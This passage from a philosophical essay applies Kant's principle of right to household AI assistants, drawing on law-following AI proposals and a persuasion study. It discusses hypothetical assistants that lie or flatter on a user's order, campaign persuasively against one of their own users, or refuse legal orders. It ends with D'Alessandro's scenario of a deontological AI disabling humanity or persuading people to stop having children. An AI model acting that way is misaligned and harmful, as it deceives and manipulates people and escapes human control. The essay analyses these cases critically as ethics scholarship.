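Some legal scholars also want AI systems to put public law first, but for different reasons. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law, refusing both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out legal ones. The paper calls agents without these limits "AI henchmen" and warns that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to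 tyranny.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the case for using law instead of moral values to constrain AI agents. Democratic legislation is more legitimate than a private moral code, the law comes from a small number of recognised sources, its prohibitions tend to be more precise than moral ones, and courts can resolve disagreements about it. Wright would agree with much of this, but for her the law takes priority because people are moral equals, and it would keep that priority even if private moral codes were equally precise.

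The Lawfare report also explains that the focus is on government because officials may have legal immunity or hope for a pardon, and because the public usually pays the damages when they break the law. The threat of prison doesn't deter AI agents, so it makes sense to design them to refuse illegal orders. The participants disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

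O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, which they compare to the invention of corporate personhood. Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, which requires an agent to obey the law whatever the principal orders, so that principals can't benefit by pushing harm onto others. This fits well with the locked door case, since Ana shouldn't be able to use the assistant to do what she may not do herself. But for Kant only persons can owe duties, so Ben would still need a claim against Ana or a company.

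Wright translates laws into logical rules, while O'Keefe and colleagues rely on current AI systems' ability to read laws as written. They expect future agents to follow changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. Their approach is more practical for a household whose disputes range from tenancy to data protection, but Wright's program exposes conflicts between rules that a system reasoning in ordinary language might obscure.

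If the law permits both deleting and keeping the journal, following the law doesn't settle the dispute, because an assistant has no legal ground for refusing either instruction. A law-following assistant would then use some other rule, such as obeying the latest message. Under Kant's principle, the absence of a law against deletion doesn't give Ana authority over Ben. An assistant that follows Kant would treat the case as undetermined and look for a decision that binds them both.

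Existing law may also fit AI systems badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules designed to stop people from manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine. On Kant's view, legislatures should correct such laws. Until they do, a company may refuse to provide a harmful service, but it may not invent new duties for the public.

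### Who judges that a law is unjust

Suppose a new law forbids members of Ben's religion to own books or private papers, and Ana cites it when she asks the assistant to delete the journal. Wright says that a rightful machine would ignore a law that clearly violates people's basic freedom and equality. But somebody has to decide whether this law violates them. If Ana, Ben or a software company decides, private judgement again seems to override public law.

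Kant denied that people have any right to overthrow their government. As Slenzok and Trzcionka explain his argument, a state can't have the final say if its subjects may overrule it by force. They accept this logic but conclude, against Kant, that people have no secure rights under a state that always has the final say.

An assistant can refuse to carry out an unjust law without overthrowing the government. If it won't delete Ben's papers, officials can still come to the flat or go to court. It would be claiming much more authority if it broke into police computers to stop them.

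Where possible, the assistant should rely on a public judgement that the law is invalid. In many countries, courts can strike down statutes that violate the constitution, and an assistant that follows their rulings doesn't need its own theory of justice. This doesn't help if the constitution is unjust or the courts support the persecution. In practice, the company that trains the model then has to judge, often in advance and for millions of users. A mistake could affect many of them, which is a reason to refuse only in clear cases.

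Kant's test of legitimacy is useful here because it depends on whether a whole people could consent to a law, not on whether the law is wise. A tax that Ana thinks is too high passes. The ban on Ben's papers fails, since his co-religionists couldn't consent to having fewer rights than everyone else. Elijah reports clear and strong intuitions that some governments, such as Norway's, are legitimate and others, such as North Korea's, are not. Particular laws are often harder to classify. Suppose a law lets the police read every household's messages without a warrant. It applies to everyone equally, but people disagree about whether everyone could accept it. On Wright's view, the violation isn't clear, so the assistant should probably comply while the company challenges the law in court. Where there is no independent court, the company must choose between complying, refusing and withdrawing its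 product from the country.

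## Requests on which the principle says nothing

Most of the flatmates' requests to their assistant don't involve unjust laws or disputed rights. Ana wants help with an email, Ben wants a chemistry problem explained, and Chen wants a recipe. Kant's principle allows these requests but doesn't help the assistant answer them well. It also allows some requests that most people would want an assistant to refuse.

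Three situations are easy to confuse here:

| Request | Result under the principle | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wants a curt email refusing to help Ben move his desk | Permissible | Whether sending it is kind or wise |
| Ana and Ben both want the living room on Friday | Undetermined | Which law binds them |
| Ana wants the automatic feeder to give her cat half its usual food | No relation of right, because a cat isn't a person | How people should treat animals |

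Only the living room dispute needs a decision that binds both sides. A court couldn't help the assistant with the email, because every admissible law permits Ana to send it.

"Permissible" is also weaker than it sounds. *The Duty of Veracity* (Wright 2019) divides actions into obligations, prohibitions and options, where an option is something a person has no duty to do or to avoid. The curt email is an option. Kant thought a good life would contain many of these. He mocked the "fantastically virtuous" person who "strews all his steps with duties, as with man-traps" and worries whether to eat meat or fish.

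### Need, and whom to help first

Chen has flu and asks the assistant to order him soup with Ana's card, but Ana says no. The assistant may not order it against her will, because helping others is a duty of virtue, which nobody may enforce. Wright gives two reasons for this. The duty requires people to make someone else's happiness their own end, and no outside pressure can make a person adopt an end. It also leaves open whom to help, how much and when, so anyone who enforced it would be imposing a private view of what it requires.

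The assistant can tell Ana that Chen has a fever and hasn't eaten since yesterday. That leaves the decision with her, and she may well change her mind.

A different problem arises when several people want help and none of them has a right to it. Suppose the flatmates let the assistant help neighbours with whatever remains of its monthly allowance. It has enough left for one long task. Dora asks for help appealing a parking fine, and an hour later Emil, who lives upstairs, asks for help with a benefits claim that is due tomorrow. Neither has paid for anything or received a promise, so the assistant wrongs nobody whichever of them it helps. (The hundred hours of computing time were different, because the university had given them to all three flatmates.)

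Dora asked first, but that doesn't settle whether she has a right to go first. Wright criticises a similar argument by Byrd and Hruschka about two people who want the same unowned apple. They hold that the person closer to it may take it, since the other can't get there in time and so merely wishes for it. Wright replies that the second person could have had the apple if the first hadn't chosen to take it. The difference between choosing and wishing doesn't settle whether the apple should go to the closest person, go to the neediest or be cut in two.

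*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk, starts from John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. "Claim" has a wider meaning here than in Kant, so Emil's need could count as one even though he can't enforce it. If his claim were three times as strong as Dora's, a weighted lottery would give him a three-in-four chance. A lottery seems reasonable when claims are close in strength. But Emil may lose his income and Dora may lose 40 euros, and most people would just help Emil.

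Suppose the assistant could help either Emil or five neighbours with equally urgent claims. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) describes a debate among philosophers who deny that harms to different people add up. Some would still help the larger group, while others would flip a fair coin, flip a weighted one, or help anyone they chose. Kant's principle is compatible with all of these approaches.

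### Lies that take nothing from anyone

For Kant, innate right includes the freedom to tell other people things, "truly and honestly, or untruly and dishonestly", because listeners can decide for themselves what to believe (*Doctrine of Right*, 6:238, in the older translation titled *The Science of Right*). He counts an untruth as a lie in the legal sense only if it directly infringes someone's right. His example is someone who tries to take what belongs to another by falsely claiming that two people have made a contract.

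Kant saw that the line between right and ethics is hard to draw. Someone who repeats a false story in good faith may be ridiculed, which seems to be a kind of harm. But Kant leaves the matter to ethics because the person was free not to believe the story.

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to tell Ben that she is out when she is in her room. Ben loses nothing he has a right to, so the principle allows the lie. It would also allow the assistant to tell Chen that his bad novel is brilliant. If Chen then spends 2,000 euros on printing it, he has still spent his own money by his own choice, unless the assistant lied to get him to buy something.

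Kant's reasoning is harder to apply to a machine, because he was describing a freedom that belongs to human beings, and an assistant has no innate right to say anything. We can treat the lie to Ben as Ana's own speech, because she ordered it. That doesn't work for the praise of the novel if nobody asked for flattery. Chen pays for a third of the assistant, and if the company advertised it as a reliable source of feedback, he may have a contractual right to an honest answer, which he wouldn't have against a friend.

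### Persuasion

Ben has a valid booking for the living room, and Ana asks the assistant to talk him out of it. Ben is free to say no, so the principle seems to allow this. But that freedom protects him less if the assistant is very persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system. In the first experiment, the conversations meant to persuade lasted a median of 14 minutes.

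| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

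The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

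In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

In a follow-up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation is unlikely to change someone's politics permanently, but its effect doesn't need to last for months to get Ben out of the living room on Friday. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, so the numbers may not carry over to an assistant that Ben uses every day.

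In his view of lies, Kant relies on listeners to decide what to believe. But participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Listeners seem to be bad at judging what to believe when claims come quickly and they have no time to check.

Ana's request passes if the assistant tells Ben only true things, but not if Ben gives up the room because the assistant falsely told him that the library is open all night. Wright argues that consent has authority only if it is both informed and uncoerced. On that view, Ben hasn't really released the room, and Ana wrongs him by using it.

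Many cases fall between honest argument and fraud. D'Alessandro points out that philosophers often define manipulation as influence through deception or pressure, but a very persuasive AI system might not need to deceive, and it's unclear how much pressure counts as a moral violation. Thirty-seven true claims, all chosen to favour Ana, might leave Ben badly misled. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) go further than Kant's principle in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, arguing that people's relationships with assistants should benefit them and preserve their autonomy. By that standard, the assistant should at least tell Ben that it is speaking for Ana, and probably shouldn't campaign against one of its own users at all.

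### Where there is no other person to wrong

Because right concerns relations between persons, many things people do to themselves fall outside its scope, even dangerous ones. If Ben tells the assistant that he wants to hurt himself and asks how, he isn't asking it to infringe anyone else's freedom, so the principle doesn't forbid an answer. It doesn't require one either, because a refusal deprives Ben of nothing that is his. The assistant should refuse and help him reach someone who can support him, out of concern for him rather than because of the principle.

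Giving Ben what he asks for doesn't necessarily respect his freedom. D'Alessandro observes that an act of self-harm can be voluntary in some sense and still be a tragedy, for example when illness or social pressure has affected the choice. An assistant that has read only a few messages can't tell how far Ben is in control of his decision.

Right does set one limit on how people treat themselves. Kant says they have a duty of right, though an internal one, not to make themselves a mere means for others. If Ben offered to become Ana's servant for life to pay off his debt, the assistant shouldn't draw up the contract, however willing he was.

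Children are persons, so they have rights under the principle too. Chen's eight-year-old niece Mia has the same innate right as he does, and the assistant may not lock her in a room to keep her quiet. Kant also argues that parents owe their children care because they brought them into the world without their consent. But an assistant isn't a parent, and the principle doesn't determine whether Mia should watch a horror film or how the assistant should answer her questions about death. Her agreement also carries less weight than an adult's. It makes sense for the assistant to follow her parents' instructions within the law, and to be more careful than the principle requires when they haven't given any. Adults with dementia raise similar problems, though in many countries a court or a signed document can name someone to decide for them.

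Kant thought that people have no relation of right with beings that lack reason, which includes animals. Ana therefore wrongs nobody in Kant's sense if she starves her cat, though Ben would wrong her by harming it. Kant condemned cruelty to animals, but only as a breach of an unenforceable duty that people owe to themselves. Many countries have laws that protect animals from their owners, and the assistant should refuse to starve the cat where such a law applies. Elsewhere, it would need a reason other than the principle to refuse.

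Future people are a more mixed case. Suppose Ana asks how to pour old paint thinner into the soil behind the building, where in ten years it will sicken a child who isn't yet born. That child has no rights today, but she will have them when the poison reaches her. Kant says right covers people's indirect influence on one another, so the delay shouldn't excuse Ana.

Victims are harder to identify when an action also affects who will exist. D'Alessandro describes how ordinary actions can slightly change when people conceive children, and therefore which children they have. A person who wouldn't otherwise have existed can't easily complain that the action left her less free than she would have been, and people who never exist presumably have no rights. An assistant helping to plan a city for the next two centuries would get very little guidance from the principle about how many people should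 live there or how well they should live.

### Equity and necessity

A right and the authority to enforce it normally go together, but Kant discusses two ambiguous cases in which one seems to occur without the other (6:234–236). Someone who appeals to equity claims a right that nobody can enforce, while someone who appeals to necessity uses force without having a right to.

One of Kant's examples of equity is a servant whose wages lose their value. Suppose he agrees to work for a year for 100 thalers, but by the time he gets paid, 100 thalers buy only what 80 bought when he signed. He would need 125 to be as well off as he expected. Kant thinks the servant is claiming something he is due, not asking for charity. But as with the business partner who did more than his share, the contract has no definite terms on which a judge could award him the other 25. Kant admits that the result is bad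 and quotes the saying that the strictest right is the greatest wrong. He thinks only a "court of conscience" can hear the complaint.

Kant says a judge may consider equity only when the judge's own rights are at stake. The Crown, for instance, may compensate people for losses they suffered in its service, even if they had accepted the risk.

This exception gives the assistant a workable rule that people can be generous with what is theirs. If the assistant stops working for a week, the company can refund Chen even though its terms don't require a refund. Ana can tell the assistant to pay Ben extra for a job that took longer than they expected. But the assistant may not take extra money from Ana just because it thinks the original price has become unfair. If the flatmates worry about inflation, they can tie payments to a price index, which would make Ben's claim definite enough to enforce.

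In Kant's case of necessity, a shipwrecked man pushes another off a plank. He acts wrongly, but no court can punish him. Kant distinguishes this from self-defence, because the man who is pushed off hasn't attacked anyone. Kant thinks lawyers have confused being exempt from punishment with acting lawfully.

An assistant can't be excused for harming someone on the grounds that it feared death. Suppose there is a fire, and Ana orders the assistant to lock a door that keeps the smoke away from her but traps Ben. A court might decide not to punish Ana, since she was terrified of dying. But the assistant isn't afraid of death, and the people who programmed it to obey such orders weren't in danger when they did so. On Kant's account, they should program it to refuse.

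### Is the rule too thin?

The principle might seem almost useless if it permits flattery, one-sided campaigning and starving a cat, and offers no way to tell a good recipe from a bad one. Defenders of law as a guide for AI face a similar worry, and *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) lists the incompleteness of law among the likely objections to its approach.

D'Alessandro doesn't count a system as morally aligned unless its moral rules cover almost any action it might take. Suppose a system has four options, A to D. Under its rules A is good and B is bad, but the rules don't cover C or D. If the system ignores morality and chooses among all four on other grounds, it won't reliably behave well. If it considers only the options its rules cover, it will choose A, even though C might be much better.

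Kant's principle would usually permit A, C and D without ranking them. The assistant then chooses by usefulness, so any other moral consideration has to be part of how usefulness is measured. If the measure is only how pleased Ana is, the assistant will write a cruel email whenever that would please her most.

How much the principle covers also depends on how one reads Kant. Wright argues that a theory of justice that tries only to maximise equal liberty may be unable to justify many important laws, because some activities cause great suffering without limiting anyone's liberty. On her own reading, the test of a law is whether everyone could consent to it, so a legislature can take suffering into account. This helps justify laws against cruelty to animals, but it doesn't help the assistant with an unkind email, since no legislature is likely to regulate that.

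A defender can reply that the principle can still be useful as a first filter, even if it doesn't cover all of ethics. Guyer describes right as an indispensable part of morality that leaves out helping others and developing one's own abilities.

This reply seems right, as long as nobody presents the filter as complete. The share of requests that the principle decides is also a poor measure of its value. An assistant may answer a thousand questions about cooking for every request to lock a flatmate out, but the lockout matters more. The principle is much less useful to a chatbot that only gives advice than to an assistant that controls doors and bank accounts.

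### Adding truthfulness and fairness

Wright would extend right itself to cover some lies that Kant seems to permit. Her dissertation begins with an oil company's spokesperson who lies about how people cause global warming. The lie needn't take anyone's property, but she argues that the law may forbid it, and that justice even requires the law to do so. The first of her two arguments resembles Kant's argument for property:

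1. The right to freedom requires that people be able to make the choices they are permitted to make.
2. People can't make some of these choices properly without relying on expert knowledge that comes from others.
3. They can't rationally rely on it unless experts have a duty not to lie about it.
4. So the right to freedom requires such a duty.

A comparison with property illustrates step 2. People couldn't build houses if they had to guard every brick, and they couldn't build them safely if they had to test for themselves whether the insulation was poisonous. Wright's second argument is that consent must be informed, and lies that undermine trust in experts cut people off from the information they need.

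Hackenburg's results support part of this argument, since the participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The argument is also stronger for an AI company than for a single liar, because a system that gives millions of people false medical information might destroy public trust in medicine.

On her PhilPeople profile, Wright limits the duty to reports of expert knowledge, such as scientific knowledge, under certain conditions, so it wouldn't cover Ana's pretence that she is out or the praise for Chen's novel. A duty not to lie also doesn't forbid honest mistakes, which are a large part of the problem with AI systems, or misleading selections of true facts. And by Wright's standards, a legislature would have to define precisely who counts as an expert and what counts as a lie before anyone could enforce the duty. A company can make its assistant truthful without waiting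 for such a law, because it would be restricting only its own product.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, offer a broader supplement. They argue that the common goals of following human intentions and of being helpful, honest and harmless are both incomplete, because they give too little guidance to AI systems that work in many fields with many parties. They also argue that the justification for both goals is of the wrong kind. They would instead align AI systems with principles that come out of fair processes. They expect these processes to produce a fuller set of principles that vary with the context and that people can justify to one another in public.

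Such principles could cover many of the requests that Kant's principle leaves open. A fair process might decide that assistants should help the neediest neighbour first, reveal whom they are speaking for, and refuse to starve pets. The process would still be private unless a public authority ran it. Earlier, this was a serious objection to letting a survey decide who dies in a car crash. It has much less force here, because an assistant that declines to flatter Chen on such a principle takes nothing from him that he has a right to. The objection is serious again when the process decides who gets the living room, because Ana and Ben would then be bound by a rule that neither had accepted.

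### Dangerous actions that break no rule

Deontology is the family of moral theories that judge actions by duties and permissions, and not primarily by the value of their results. It looks like a cautious choice for an AI system, because many versions have strong rules against harming people. D’Alessandro argues that these rules could nevertheless lead a powerful system to extreme conclusions. One of his arguments runs as follows:

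1. Having a child causes a person to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harming is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harm.
4. The expected benefits of a life aren't dramatically greater than its harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

A system that accepted this might try to stop people from using it to bring billions of new people into existence. If it aimed only to minimise its own future wrongs, it might disable humanity first. If it refused to commit any serious wrong to reach that goal, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children, and might need to convince only a small group of leaders.

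The first half of this argument doesn't apply to Kant's principle of right, which isn't a rule against causing pain and so contains nothing corresponding to step 3. The principle clearly forbids disabling or sterilising people without their consent, but it doesn't forbid persuading them to consent. D'Alessandro thinks human extinction could be a catastrophe even if everyone agreed to it, if their agreement resulted from a campaign by a superhumanly persuasive system. Under the principle of right, such a campaign might wrong nobody if it used only true statements.

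Libertarian deontology, which centres on people's right to control themselves, is probably the closest to Kant's principle of the theories he considers. He thinks it may avoid some of these problems, but he raises others, such as a monopolist who buys up all of a vital resource and a hobbyist who engineers deadly viruses in his garage. The hobbyist uses his own equipment and hasn't yet touched anyone. A general law allowing this would endanger everyone, so a Kantian has good reason to call the hobbyist's work wrong. But that conclusion depends on how much risk people may impose on one another, and the principle contains no measure of risk.

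Adding a rule about risk is difficult too. As D'Alessandro explains, almost every action has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so a system that avoided all such chances couldn't act. A designer could instead forbid actions whose risk is above some threshold, but any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A threshold also doesn't help when every option is above it. A system that had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction would need a way to rank the two, and a rule that forbids both doesn't provide one.

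The simplest remedy is to put a list of safety rules ahead of everything else. D'Alessandro warns that this can make a moral theory incoherent, because the theory may require exactly what the safety rules forbid. Kant's principle is less likely to have this problem than a theory that tells the system to minimise harm, because it mostly gives permissions. Nobody has to use a permission, so a company can forbid its assistant to help with viruses or run mass persuasion campaigns without contradicting the principle. A conflict can still arise when the assistant owes somebody a service. If Ben has paid for help with any legal project, he could complain when the assistant turns one down as too dangerous, so the company should state its safety limits before he pays.
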